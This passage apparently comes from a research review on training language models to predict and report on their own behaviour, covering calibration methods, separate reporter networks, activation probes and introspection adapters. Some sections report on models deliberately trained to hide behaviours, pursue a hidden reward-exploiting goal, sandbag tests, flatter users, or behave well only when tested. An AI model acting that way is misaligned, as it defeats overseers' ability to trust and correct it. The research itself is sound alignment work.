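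Every update changes the weights and so changes the right answers, which Chang and Lipson call a moving target. Recomputing the answers after each batch of ten weights would have taken a lot of computation, so they copied all the weights at the start of each pass and used the copy as labels until the pass ended. This is relabeling in rounds on a very small scale. After 100 passes, the total squared error fell from 90.16 to 32.10, but the network still reproduced its own weights poorly.

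They then tried a method they call regeneration, which changes the network directly to fit its report by overwriting each weight with the value the network predicts for it. Alternating regeneration with ordinary training reduced the error to 0.86 after ten rounds, and the weights stayed at ordinary sizes. Regeneration alone quickly drove every weight to zero, which produced a network that predicts its own weights perfectly but does nothing else.

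Adding a second task didn't produce a stable balance either. When Chang and Lipson also trained the network to recognize digits, it reached 90.4 percent accuracy, compared with 96.3 percent for the same network trained only on digits. Its self-replication improved at first and then got worse, because training increasingly favored digit recognition. A useful second task can therefore prevent the trivial solution but still leave the self-reports inaccurate.

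### Later tests of these results

No independent group seems to have repeated Premakumar and colleagues' experiments. The closest follow-up is *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) by Farrell, Ziman and Graziano, two of whom also worked on the original. They trained image classifiers to predict their own attention, the pattern that sets how much each part of an image counts. Other networks then learned to tell real attention patterns from scrambled ones.

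Those other networks were right 70.6 percent of the time about classifiers that predicted their own attention and 52.8 percent of the time about ordinary ones. Guessing would give 50 percent. When the judging networks had also learned to predict their own attention, the figures rose to 80.9 and 54.6 percent. The two kinds of classifier didn't differ significantly in classification accuracy.

This supports the suggestion that self-prediction makes a network easier for others to read. But the self-predicting classifiers had extra components that switched off some of their attention, and the judges saw the resulting pattern. Switching off attention may by itself have made real patterns easier to recognize. Spotting a scrambled pattern is also easier than predicting what a network will do.

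Other researchers have extended these ideas rather than replicating them. In *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026), a network predicts how changes to its own structure would affect it, instead of predicting its current activations. *Constructing Organism Networks from Collaborative Self-Replicators* (2022) counts a network as a self-replicator if every weight it outputs is within a set margin of the real one. *Self-Replicating Neural Programs* (2021) argues that neural network quines don't truly replicate themselves, because they depend on outside machinery for training and copying.

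### Two controls for language models

If a language model predicts itself better after training, it may have learned more about itself or become easier to predict. Researchers need at least two controls to distinguish these explanations.

The first is to compare the variety of the model's behavior before and after training. Suppose its choices between A and B were evenly split before training and are 90 percent A afterward, while its self-predictions improve from 70 to 90 percent accurate. Always predicting A would now be right 90 percent of the time, so the improvement isn't evidence of self-knowledge. Entropy, a standard measure of variety, would fall from 1 bit to about 0.47.

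Binder and colleagues controlled for this by choosing test prompts on which the trained and untrained models had similar entropy. Guo and colleagues checked that each type of behavior kept roughly its original share. They also scored the explanations separately on cases where removing a hint changed the answer and cases where it didn't, because a model that always reported "no change" would do well only on the second kind.

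The model's behavior also needs to vary before training. Guo and colleagues point out that if a model refuses nearly every harmful request regardless of the user's stated role, nearly every explanation is "would not change". The model can learn to repeat that explanation without learning anything about itself.

But behavior can be varied and still easy to predict. A model might learn to answer A to long questions and B to short ones. Its answers could stay evenly split, so the first control would not detect a problem, yet anyone who noticed the rule could predict them perfectly.

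The second control therefore tests whether the new behavior is also easier for an outside model to predict. Researchers train one copy of the outside model on the old behavior and another on the new, with the same number of examples. Suppose the original model's accuracy at predicting itself rises from 60 to 80 percent. If the outside model's accuracy is 50 percent on the old behavior and 70 percent on the new, simpler behavior could explain the whole gain, but that explanation is much less likely if the outside model's accuracy is 50 percent on both.

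Guo and colleagues used a fresh copy of the original model as the outside model, so differences in ability don't skew the comparison. But the copy already behaves like the original, which may make the old behavior easier for it to predict and could hide some simplification in the new behavior. A model from another family avoids this problem. It may be a weaker predictor overall, but that matters less when comparing its own scores on the old and new behavior. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, neither control supported the explanation that the behavior had simply become easier to predict.

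These controls can show that behavior became simpler, but not that self-report training caused it, since other training can also narrow a model's behavior. To isolate the cause, researchers could train a second copy on the same questions with labels that describe a different model. If the second copy's behavior becomes just as simple, learning to self-report didn't cause the change.

### When the change is harmful and when it is useful

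Changing behavior to fit a report does harm when the behavior was fine and the report was wrong. A model that underestimates itself could lose an ability, and one that wrongly reports that it would help with a dangerous request could become willing to help. Checking the reports against the current model would not reveal either problem, because the reports would by then be accurate. The developer also has to compare the behavior with what it was before training, or with what it should be.

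The change is useful when the report describes how the model ought to behave but the model doesn't behave that way. Pres and colleagues note that models often describe themselves as helpful, harmless and honest on questionnaires but don't reliably act that way. They propose using those descriptions as a training signal, so that models show the traits they report. A model could also write prompts that it predicts will make it break a rule, and the developer could train it to follow the rule when given the prompts that work.

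Their broader argument is that ordinary training judges each response separately, while some faults appear only when responses are compared. For example, a model that changes its answer to suit the user's opinion may look reasonable in each conversation. They propose adding a term to the usual training objective:

ordinary objective + λ × average consistency score

The consistency score can compare two answers, or a self-description with the behavior it describes, and λ sets the score's weight. Pres and colleagues argue that judging whether two responses agree is much easier than writing responses that do, so existing models could supply the scores. They also expect the two kinds of training to help each other, because a well-behaved model should be easier to explain and an explainable model should be easier to control.

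They acknowledge that a model could satisfy the consistency score by becoming so cautious that it never contradicts itself. To prevent this, they propose continuing to reward helpful and specific answers, or limiting how far the model can move from its earlier behavior. They leave open how often consistency would make models too rigid. They also consider the concern that a model with a stable picture of itself might recognize when it is being tested and behave well only then. They reply that a model trained to describe itself faithfully might report such an intention. But this would work only if the training extended to that intention, and a model that behaved well in every test would already look consistent to the developer.

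Pres and colleagues make a conceptual case and report no experiments of their own. The closest large test is in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), by Africa and Mani of the UK AI Security Institute, who applied seven consistency methods to 108 models they had deliberately trained to misbehave. Most of the methods compare answers with other answers rather than with self-reports, so the evidence is indirect.

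Consistency training reduced reward hacking (a model exploiting flaws in how it is scored) in 63 percent of runs and emergent misalignment (broader misbehavior caused by narrow training on bad examples) in 72 percent. But it reduced sycophancy (here, agreeing with a user's wrong answer) in only 25 percent of runs and increased it in more. The training targets were the models' own outputs, and the sycophantic models already agreed with users very consistently.

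Africa and Mani also fine-tuned models on their own answers without any consistency step. This reduced reward hacking in 70 percent of runs and left sycophancy almost unchanged, so the consistency step may have contributed little to the improvements and caused much of the added sycophancy. Consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 percentage points in base Llama models but had almost no average effect on it in versions that Meta had already trained to follow instructions.

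## Keeping the reporter separate from the model it describes

Training a model to report on itself can change its behavior, because the same weights produce the reports and the behavior. If the reporter has its own parameters and this training adjusts only those, the facts it reports stay the same. Other training can still change those facts by changing the model.

Designs differ in how far they separate the two:

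| Design | What learning to report adjusts | Can it change the model's answers? |
|---|---|---|
| One reward for answer and confidence, as in RLCR | The model's weights, through the whole response | Yes |
| Separate rewards for answer and confidence | The model's weights, through the confidence statement only | Yes, indirectly |
| A separate network that reads the model's internal states | The separate network | No |
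| An add-on trained after the model is frozen | The add-on | Only while it is attached |

### The case for separate rewards

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, give two mathematical arguments for separating confidence from correctness. The first is that reinforcement learning for correctness makes models overconfident. Every right response earns the same reward, so training does not push the model to spread its probability over several of them, and they argue that it will settle on one. It then stays just as confident on similar questions, where that response may be wrong.

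This assumes that training reaches the best possible reward and that no extra term keeps the responses varied. Even then, the proof shows less than the paper claims, because any mixture of right responses earns full reward, as the paper's appendix acknowledges. The reward therefore permits a single response but doesn't require it. "Confidence" here means the probability of producing a particular response, which can differ from the confidence a model states.

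Their measurements give mixed support. After GRPO training on mathematics, Qwen3-8B's calibration error based on response probabilities fell from 0.31 to 0.25, while its measured overconfidence rose from 0.31 to 0.36. By their definition, overconfidence is part of calibration error and can't exceed it, so they must have computed one of the two differently. Both measures fell when calculated from the model's stated confidence. The trained model was still badly overconfident, but it's not clear that training made it worse.

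Their second argument is that improving accuracy and improving calibration pull the weights in opposite directions. It assumes that the model is overconfident on a question and that its more confident responses are more often right. After a standard rescaling, the overlap between the two gradients is:

overlap = −(slope of the calibration penalty) × covariance of correctness and confidence

Both factors are positive under these assumptions, so the overlap is negative. Making correct responses more likely also makes confident ones more likely, so average confidence rises when calibration requires it to fall.

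However, the derivation holds accuracy fixed while confidence moves. Suppose a model gives a right response 40 percent of the time, with confidence 0.9, and a wrong one 60 percent of the time, with confidence 0.7. Its average confidence is 78 percent and its accuracy 40. If training makes the two responses equally likely, confidence rises to 80 percent but accuracy rises to 50, so the gap shrinks from 38 points to 30. For a squared penalty on the gap, letting accuracy move too gives:

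overlap = −2 × (average confidence − accuracy) × [covariance − accuracy × (1 − accuracy)]

Confidence lies between 0 and 1, so the covariance can't exceed accuracy × (1 − accuracy), and for an overconfident model this overlap is never negative. The conflict therefore arises only when a calibration step treats the measured accuracy as fixed. Such a step can lower average confidence by making confident responses rarer, even though they are usually correct.

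### Separate rewards in one model

In Ma and colleagues' method, DCPO, the model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence. The reward for a right answer applies only to the text before the marker. The text after it gets a separate reward:

confidence reward = −|confidence − (½ × correctness + ½ × group success rate)|

If six of eight answers in a group are right, the target is 0.875 for a right answer and 0.375 for a wrong one. The group rate makes the target less noisy, and the individual result trains the model to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. But if the penalty is absolute distance, a model that couldn't make that distinction would do best to report 0.875 every time, although it is right only 75 percent of the time. The squared penalty in RLCR avoids this problem.

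DCPO removes the incentive to answer wrongly on purpose, because the confidence reward never applies to the answer. Training the confidence reports can still affect the answers, because both come from the same weights.

In Ma and colleagues' tests on five sets of mathematics problems, models trained with DCPO were right 60.8 percent of the time, compared with 60.4 percent for GRPO and 56.5 percent for RLCR. DCPO's calibration error was 0.128, slightly below RLCR's 0.139. When they removed the separation, accuracy fell to 57.3 percent and calibration error roughly doubled to 0.258. This result is better evidence for the method than the gradient argument.

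### A separate network that reads internal states

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, take confidence out of the model's weights altogether. Their method, CoCal, adds a small network to ordinary GRPO training:

1. At each of 120 steps, the current model writes eight responses to each of 256 mathematics problems, and a program marks each response right or wrong.
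2. GRPO updates the model using only those marks.
3. The developer saves the model's hidden states for each response, which are the numbers its last layer computes as it writes. CoCal uses the state at the final token (the last piece of text) and the average over the whole response.
4. The small network learns to predict the mark from the saved states, with a squared penalty for errors.

The network outputs a number from 0 to 1, which is the confidence report. Ni and colleagues trained the network in about 15 seconds after the run, using the saved data in its original order. Nothing passes from the network back to the model, so GRPO produces the same model it would have produced without the network.

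The table gives Qwen3-8B's averages over five sets of mathematics problems. Discrimination is the chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, and guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 53.9 | 0.105 | 0.857 |
| DCPO | 58.8 | 0.139 | 0.831 |
| CoCal | 63.8 | 0.096 | 0.896 |

RLCR's calibration was nearly as good as CoCal's, but its accuracy was 9.9 points lower. DCPO's accuracy was 5.0 points lower than CoCal's. CoCal has the same accuracy as GRPO by construction, so these gaps are the accuracy that RLCR and DCPO lost by training confidence in shared weights.

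That loss varies a lot between experiments. Ma and colleagues found none for DCPO, using the same model and training problems. Ni and colleagues' GRPO model scored 3.4 points higher than Ma and colleagues' did, and their DCPO model scored 2.0 points lower. When Wang, Luo and colleagues reran RLCR, as described earlier, it matched the accuracy of ordinary reinforcement learning. In Ni and colleagues' tests on the larger Qwen3-14B, RLCR was at most two points below GRPO on four of the five problem sets. Sharing weights can clearly reduce accuracy, but a loss of 9.9 points is probably near the high end.

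CoCal's advantage in calibration was much larger on factual questions, which none of the methods had trained on. The best version of CoCal here used a target of zero for a wrong answer and the group's success rate for a right one. Its calibration error was 0.104, compared with 0.354 for RLCR and 0.483 for DCPO. These targets lower the network's estimates. If a model is right 60 percent of the time, a network that can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones will learn to predict the average target, which is only 0.36. Lower estimates help calibration when accuracy is low, and here it was about 31 percent. But they can't explain why the version of CoCal trained on plain right-or-wrong marks also had better discrimination than RLCR and DCPO, at 0.726 compared with 0.666 and 0.624.

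### Why answers from earlier checkpoints helped

Ni and colleagues also trained the same kind of network after GRPO finished, using new responses from the final model. They kept the questions and the number of responses the same. Collecting the 245,760 new responses would take about 14 hours on one high-end GPU, whereas CoCal reuses responses already produced during training.

This second version did worse than CoCal, with a calibration error of 0.120 and discrimination of 0.872, even though all its labels came from the final model. CoCal also did better on both measures in seven of eight comparisons with different amounts of data.

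CoCal's older labels did no harm because they describe recorded answers rather than questions, so they stay true as the model changes. But the hidden states saved with them may differ from the final model's.

The older responses also include more mistakes, because a model makes fewer as it improves. Ni and colleagues suggest that training on these mistakes reduces overconfidence. On test answers, 64 percent of which were right, the network trained afterward had an average confidence of 71 percent, and CoCal had an average of 64 percent.

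Lower confidence doesn't always help, though. On the AMC 2023 competition problems, which the model got right 86 percent of the time, both networks' confidence was too low, and CoCal had the larger error (0.118 compared with 0.083). CoCal's better average discrimination in mathematics also comes almost entirely from one set, MATH500. The network trained afterward discriminated better on three of the other four. The factual questions are stronger evidence for using earlier answers. On those, CoCal's average discrimination was 0.726, compared with 0.667 for the network trained afterward.

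Labels about questions don't have this protection. Ni and colleagues trained another version to predict, from the prompt alone, how often the model would get a question right. Its targets were success rates measured throughout training, so the early ones could be out of date by the end. On mathematics, its calibration error was 0.124 and its discrimination 0.785, compared with 0.103 and 0.884 for a version that also saw the response. Much of that gap must come from not seeing the response. They could have measured how much came from old labels by retraining the network on success rates from the final model.

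### Whether a separate reader survives an update

A separate network stops learning when its training ends, but its input still comes from the current model. Its reports can therefore change when the model changes, as long as the model's internal states keep roughly the same meaning.

Separate reporter networks seem to keep working as the model changes within a single training run. Ni and colleagues applied networks trained on data from one stage to checkpoints from another, and calibration error stayed between 0.092 and 0.119. Networks trained alongside GRPO also worked on models trained with DCPO, and their estimates were more accurate than the models' own stated confidence. These networks were less reliable on later RLCR models, perhaps because RLCR changes how a model writes its responses.

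Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) similarly predicted success rates on whole questions in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*. They trained a small, separate network on one checkpoint's hidden states and used it to predict how later checkpoints would perform, which cut testing time from an hour to about three minutes. On the checkpoint used for training, its average discrimination was 0.79, compared with 0.68 for a LoRA add-on trained for the same purpose.

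Ordinary fine-tuning can be more disruptive. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes to detect things such as harmful requests or personal information from models' internal states, then updated the models without changing the probes. After fine-tuning, the probes' discrimination fell by at least 0.05 in 43 to 54 percent of cases, depending on the method, and about one probe in seven became unusable. After quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory, such drops occurred in only 2 percent of cases.

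Probes retrained on the updated models typically recovered 98 percent of the loss, so the information was usually still present in the models. Duan also found a repair that needs no labels. It runs the same prompts through the old and new models, learns a mapping from the new internal states to the old ones, and applies the old probe to the mapped states. This repaired all 111 stale cases in the test.

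But Duan's probes detect facts about the text, which stay the same when the model changes. When a reporter describes what the model knows, the facts themselves may change. Mapping the new states back to the old ones could then restore the old answer along with the old format. For example, if the model has just learned a fact and the mapping makes its internal state look as it did before, the probe may still report that the model doesn't know it. A developer would need to test the repaired reporter on questions whose answers have changed.

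How well a probe works also depends on where it reads the model's states. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Probes for who wrote a text transferred with little loss when they read the states at the text. At the position where the answer forms, even probes trained on the post-trained model often did worse than probes for the original model.

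### One add-on for many models

A reporter trained on one model may depend on details of that model. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead trained one reporter on many models. For most experiments, they fine-tuned hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B, giving each a known behavior, such as downplaying fire risks or adding errors when asked to fix spelling. They then froze the copies and trained a single LoRA add-on, the introspection adapter, to make each copy describe its own behavior when asked about unusual habits. A second stage trained the adapter to prefer accurate descriptions to inaccurate ones.

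Shenoy and colleagues had chosen the behaviors, so they didn't need to measure anything to get the labels. The copies were frozen, so training the adapter couldn't make the labels out of date. But the labels recorded what the fine-tuning was supposed to teach, and some copies fine-tuned for rare behaviors never showed them in testing. Leaving those copies out made little difference. The labels also describe each copy without the adapter, and attaching it may change how the copy behaves.

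Training the adapter across many fine-tuned copies of a model makes it harder for it to succeed by memorizing. The adapter and the questions are the same for every copy, but the right answer differs, so the adapter has to use whatever fine-tuning changed in each one. Memorizing the training copies also wouldn't help with new ones. With Qwen3-14B, the adapter correctly described behaviors it had not trained on in 20.5 percent of responses when it was trained on one category of behavior, and in 64.4 percent when it was trained on seven.

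The adapter also worked on models that other researchers had built in different ways. AuditBench is a set of 56 models trained to have hidden behaviors and not to admit them. The adapter produced at least one correct description for 50 of them. An AI investigator with the adapter identified the behavior 59 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent with the next-best tool. Another model had 52 behaviors that all served a hidden goal of exploiting flaws in the system that scored it. It admitted 16 of the behaviors with the adapter and 2 without it, but it never admitted the goal.

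Other results suggest that the adapter partly learned which kinds of answer were likely. It often attributed behaviors from its training set to models that didn't have them, especially the original Llama. When Shenoy and colleagues applied it to two models that deliberately underperform on tests, 33 percent of its responses described this kind of behavior, compared with 16 percent for AuditBench models, which don't do this. Its descriptions of the two models also mentioned passwords, as its training examples had, rather than what the models actually did.

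The adapter was also better at reporting behaviors that fine-tuning had added than those present from the start. It described two AuditBench behaviors in 22 and 26 percent of responses when fine-tuning added them after the adapter was trained. When the behaviors were already in the model used to train the adapter, the rates were 8 and 10 percent. So the adapter has learned a method that works on new models, but it is best at reporting how a model differs from the one it started from. That helps a developer who wants to know what an update changed, but it is less useful for a full account of the model.

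An adapter that made only the simplest kind of LoRA change to a single layer reached 69 percent of the full adapter's performance, which suggests the information was already easy to reach inside the model. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* describes an even smaller add-on, with a few thousand parameters, that helps a model explain its own internal patterns. Researchers train it on patterns whose meaning they already know. Shenoy and colleagues don't claim that their adapter gives a model introspection in the strict sense, meaning access to facts about itself that its training data couldn't supply.

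### What happens to the model's own reports

Keeping the reporter separate protects the model's behavior but leaves the model's own statements uncorrected. When Ni and colleagues asked their GRPO-trained model to state its confidence on mathematics problems, its stated confidence averaged 97 percent, but only 60 percent of its answers were right. CoCal doesn't change the confidence the model states. A developer can show users the separate network's estimate instead, but only with access to the model's hidden states, which companies don't usually provide for closed models.

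A probe's success at reading a fact from a model's internal states is also not evidence that the model can report that fact. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) describes tests in which a model had to recall which task belonged to which item in its prompt. When the open model gpt-oss-20B chose the wrong task, a probe could still find the right one in its internal states 73 percent of the time.

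A separate estimate is enough for some purposes. The version of CoCal that reads only the prompt gives its estimate in 25 to 44 milliseconds, before the model has written anything, so a system could use it to send hard questions to a stronger model. But the model can't use that estimate while reasoning, or explain it to a user, unless the system adds it to the prompt.

The developer could instead train the model to state the network's number. This would improve the model's own reports, but it would put reporting back into the shared weights, where it could change the answers that the number describes. Introspection adapters avoid this problem as long as they remain removable. If a developer permanently merges an adapter into the model, the labels still describe the model without the adapter, but users interact with the merged model.

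## Whether self-predictions follow a change in behavior

If a model's statements about itself changed automatically whenever its behavior did, they would not need correcting after an update. Researchers have tested whether this happens by changing a model's behavior without giving it new labels about itself, then asking it to predict what it would do.

### The before-and-after test

The test has four steps:

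1. Train a model to predict its own behavior.
2. Fine-tune it on ordinary examples of different behavior, with no self-report questions or labels.
3. On prompts it has not trained on, record both what the changed model does and what it predicts it would do.
4. Keep the prompts on which the old and new behavior differ, and count how often the predictions match each.

Self-predictions have followed the change if most of them match the model's new behavior. If few match either the old or the new behavior, the fine-tuning may have damaged the model's ability to predict itself.

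Even when the predictions favor the new behavior, the model may not be drawing on internal information. It may be inferring the behavior from the fine-tuning examples, if they would reveal it to any reader, or from the question alone, if most models would behave that way. Blandfort and Pawar's results make the second explanation plausible. They showed 12 models the exact questions from nine behavioral tests and asked them to predict their own results. These predictions had a correlation of 0.24 with the models' actual behavior, while predictions about "capable AI agents in general" had a correlation of 0.28 with it.

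### GPT-4o after training on Claude's answers

Binder and colleagues ran the first major version of this test in October 2024. They trained GPT-4o on about 30,000 questions about its own short responses, which raised its accuracy on new kinds of prompt from 32.6 to 49.4 percent. They then fine-tuned it on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, none of which involved predicting anything.

In one example, the model continues a list of countries with "Somalia" before the fine-tuning and "China" afterward, so the correct prediction of its answer's second character changes from "o" to "h". On test prompts where GPT-4o's behavior had changed, its predictions matched the new behavior 35.4 percent of the time and the old behavior 21.7 percent.

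At least 43 percent of GPT-4o's predictions therefore matched neither its old behavior nor its new behavior. The predictions shifted with the change, but most were still wrong. Some of the 21.7 percent that matched the old behavior probably did so by chance rather than from memory, because some letters and words are common answers.

GPT-4 gave similar results, but the effect in GPT-3.5 was weak. GPT-3.5 was also poor at predicting itself before the change, beating an outside model trained on the same facts by only 0.8 percentage points. Binder and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 wasn't capable enough to work out both its answer and a property of that answer in a single step.

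GPT-4o's predictions still favored the new behavior after they adjusted for any loss of variety in its responses.

It is harder to tell whether the new behavior could be predicted from the fine-tuning data alone. The test prompts were not in that data, and Binder and colleagues argue that another model trained on the same 1,000 examples would probably have changed in different ways. But they did not measure how well another model could predict the new behavior from the data. They could have trained a second model on GPT-4o's old behavior, shown it Claude's responses, and asked it to predict the changed GPT-4o. If Claude usually rejected the wealth-seeking option, for example, the second model could guess that GPT-4o now did so too, but it would have more trouble guessing the second letter of a country.

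Comparisons made before the change suggest that another model would predict the behavior less accurately. Llama 70B, trained on GPT-4o's behavior, predicted it with 36.6 percent accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4 percent accuracy. When the roles were reversed, more training data didn't close the gap. GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama leveled off at about 35 percent after 10,000 examples, compared with 48.5 percent for Llama predicting itself.

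The change in behavior was also deliberately small. Binder and colleagues noticed that fine-tuning on more of Claude's responses made the models lose their ability to predict themselves. A larger update might therefore leave a model with poor predictions rather than outdated ones. Early tests suggested that mixing self-prediction examples into the fine-tuning would help, but the researchers left them out to keep the experiment simple. The labels on such examples would be out of date unless the developer measured them again.

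### Simulating an answer or recalling a description

Binder and colleagues propose that the models predict themselves by self-simulation, in which a model computes the response it would give and then reports a property of it. Suppose a model is asked what the second character of its response to "Near the summits of Mount" would be. Under this proposal, the network's earlier layers compute "Fuji" and later layers extract the "u". Both steps happen before the model writes anything, because the experiments did not let it reason in text first.

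A self-simulated prediction uses the same computation as the real answer, so when the answer changes, the prediction does too. The training labels only have to teach the model to extract the relevant property of that answer. A model could instead learn a description of itself from the labels, such as "I usually choose the cautious option", and recall it when asked. That description would become inaccurate if later training changed the model's choices without updating it.

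One result from Binder and colleagues is hard to explain if the models relied on a stored description of their behavior, though the researchers did not look inside the models to check. The training labels recorded only the model's most likely answer, yet the trained models' predictions also reflected how likely their second and third choices were. When Llama predicted the second character of an animal's name, the average error in its probabilities fell from 23.0 to 8.7 points. An outside model trained on the same labels reached only 21.3. On some other questions, such as ethical choices, Llama had no clear advantage.

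Blandfort and Pawar repeated this kind of training on four newer models. They then tested whether each model could predict its response to a single prompt and whether it could describe its tendencies, such as how often it abandons a correct answer under pressure in different subjects. The table gives the accuracy of the single-prompt predictions and the correlation between each model's reported tendencies and its measured behavior.

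| Model | Single prompts, before → after | Tendencies, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 45.8% → 73.6% | 0.18 → 0.19 |
| Qwen3-30B | 34.2% → 70.2% | 0.13 → 0.20 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 52.9% → 64.7% | 0.03 → −0.03 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.2% → 71.4% | 0.02 → 0.04 |

One hypothesis is that a model already represents its next response while processing a prompt, so training only has to connect that information to the report. A tendency across many prompts would not be represented in any one pass through the network, so training could only teach the model a stored description that associates a type of situation with a rate. The proposed test is to use probes on the models' internal states.

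If they are right, a model's predictions about single responses should follow a change in the model, but its reports about its tendencies often should not. Their one-round relabeling experiment doesn't settle this, because Llama's predictions fit its new behavior better than its old, while Qwen's fit its old behavior better.

### Where self-prediction fails

A model that simulates itself within a single forward pass should be able to predict only its short answers, and Binder and colleagues found that their models failed on longer ones. Most did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting the main character's name in a story they would write, the length of a response, or whether a film review would be positive.

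The models also mostly failed to predict whether their answer to a question would be correct, and many of the labels in self-knowledge training record this. A model that can simulate its answer still has to judge whether the answer is true. The before-and-after result for second characters and wealth-seeking choices therefore may not hold for "I know" and "I don't know".

Llama learned to predict its own sycophancy, measured by whether it would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Its predictions were right 74.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. But GPT-4o, trained on the same facts about Llama, was right 76.5 percent of the time. Llama may have been relying on the same cues in the questions as GPT-4o. If so, its predictions would not necessarily change when its sycophancy did.

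Newer models may be able to predict their own behavior further ahead. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 to predict, without reasoning in text, which of two actions it would choose in an ethical dilemma after reasoning at length. Its predictions were closer to its eventual choices than its immediate answers to the dilemma were. But being asked about its eventual choice may just have led the model to consider the dilemma more carefully. It also had to predict only its choice, not the reasoning it would write beforehand.

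### Models that describe newly trained tendencies

Some models can describe a tendency that fine-tuning has just given them, even without training in self-prediction. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code or make risky decisions, using examples that never named the tendency. When asked afterward, the models could describe it. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) gives "The code I write is insecure" as an example of such a description.

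These descriptions followed the change in behavior, but the fine-tuning data was enough to produce them. Anyone who read thousands of examples of insecure code could predict what a model trained on them would do. The models may have inferred and stored the same prediction during training. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) mentions a follow-up by Bozoukov and colleagues, who traced the effect to a direction in the model's internal states specific to the tendency.

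Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to choose on behalf of 100 imaginary people, for example between two condos. Each person gave random weights to five features of the options. The training data contained example choices but not the weights. The models' reports of how much each feature mattered had a correlation of about 0.5 with the weights behind their new choices. Models without the fine-tuning could not guess the weights at all, which rules out guessing from the question. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) describes the experiment in detail.

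A statistician could still estimate the weights from the choices in the training data, and Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that the models might have learned and stored them in the same way. They also trained the models on examples of accurate reports, which raised the correlation to about 0.75 for kinds of choice the examples did not cover.

Behavior that changes as a side effect is a harder test, because the training examples don't show it directly. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code. Both datasets made the models more harmful in general. They then fine-tuned the models on correct answers or secure code to reverse the effect. At each stage, they measured how harmful the models' responses were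 and asked the models to rate themselves on scales such as harmless to harmful. Scores in the table are averaged over the three sizes and range from 0 (harmless) to 1 (most harmful).

| Training data | Measured harm, after bad data → after good data | Self-rating, after bad data → after good data |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.71 → 0.43 | 0.62 → 0.14 |
| Code | 0.39 → 0.24 | 0.36 → 0.23 |

The original models scored close to zero on both measures, so the self-ratings rose and fell with the behavior. But the trivia models' self-ratings fell by about three quarters, while their measured harm fell by only about two fifths. This gap came mainly from the two smaller models, which rated themselves as much less harmful while their responses remained harmful. The two scales aren't directly comparable, since the harm score used the worst of ten responses to each prompt, but a developer who relied on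 the self-ratings would still have overestimated how well the correction had worked.

One would expect this if the self-ratings partly followed the latest training data rather than the behavior. Vaugrante and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained on bad data may simply learn to describe itself as bad. An even simpler explanation for the trivia models is that a model trained to give wrong answers might also give the wrong answer when asked whether it is good or evil. The second explanation can't account for the models trained on insecure code, whose self-ratings also rose.

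### Predicting a newly trained first word

Naphade and colleagues tested whether ordinary fine-tuning can teach a model to predict its own behavior. They trained Qwen3-8B to answer each of 500 ordinary questions with one of 50 random labels as the first or second word of its response. They then asked the model what its first or second word would be, a task it had never practiced, and allowed only the 50 labels as answers. The model was better at giving the label it had learned for each question after the fine-tuning than before.

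The random labels can't be inferred from the questions, so the model's new answers must come from the fine-tuning. But the fine-tuning data contains all of these answers. Anyone with the list of 500 questions and labels could look them up, so the model didn't have to predict its behavior on anything new.

The model may not have understood that the question was about itself. The question about its first word includes the original prompt, so a model that ignored the rest and started its usual response would answer correctly. Allowing only the 50 labels as answers makes this easier, including for the second word, because the model can't give any other word. Binder and colleagues avoided this problem by asking about properties such as the second character of the response, which a model can't get right just by answering the prompt.

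The experiment shows that a newly trained response can carry over to the model's answer when it is asked about that response, but not that the model would detect a change that its training data didn't state explicitly.

### Objections about privileged access

Much of the debate over these results is about privileged access, meaning access to facts about oneself that an outside observer doesn't have. A model could track a change in its behavior without privileged access. It could infer its new tendency from the fine-tuning data and give an up-to-date report, even if an outsider could infer the same thing from that data. But privileged access would make tracking more reliable, because the report wouldn't depend on the data revealing the change.

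Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, propose that a model introspects only if its method of learning about itself is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. They compare introspection under weaker definitions to a person reading a thermometer to tell whether they have a fever. The person may answer correctly, but so could anyone else who read the thermometer.

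In one study, four models each wrote a sentence and then judged whether their temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into choosing each word, was high or low. They nearly always answered "high" if the prompt had asked for a crazy sentence and "low" if it had asked for a factual one. Each model judged its own temperature no more accurately than other models did, and none did better than chance.

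Temperature is hard for a model to report, though, because it usually affects only how the program picks a word from the model's output probabilities, and the network has no direct record of it. A model's likely answer to a prompt depends on its internal computation, so a failure to report temperature is weak evidence about whether the model can predict its answers. Song and colleagues accept that Binder and colleagues found evidence of privileged access in larger, fine-tuned models.

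Their standard still casts doubt on the practical value of that result. A developer can run the model on the prompt and read the second character of its output, which takes about as much compute as asking for a prediction and is far more accurate. Binder and colleagues make the same point about their own tasks. Self-reports would save more work on tendencies, which can take hundreds of runs to measure, but Blandfort and Pawar found that training on single prompts barely helped with those.

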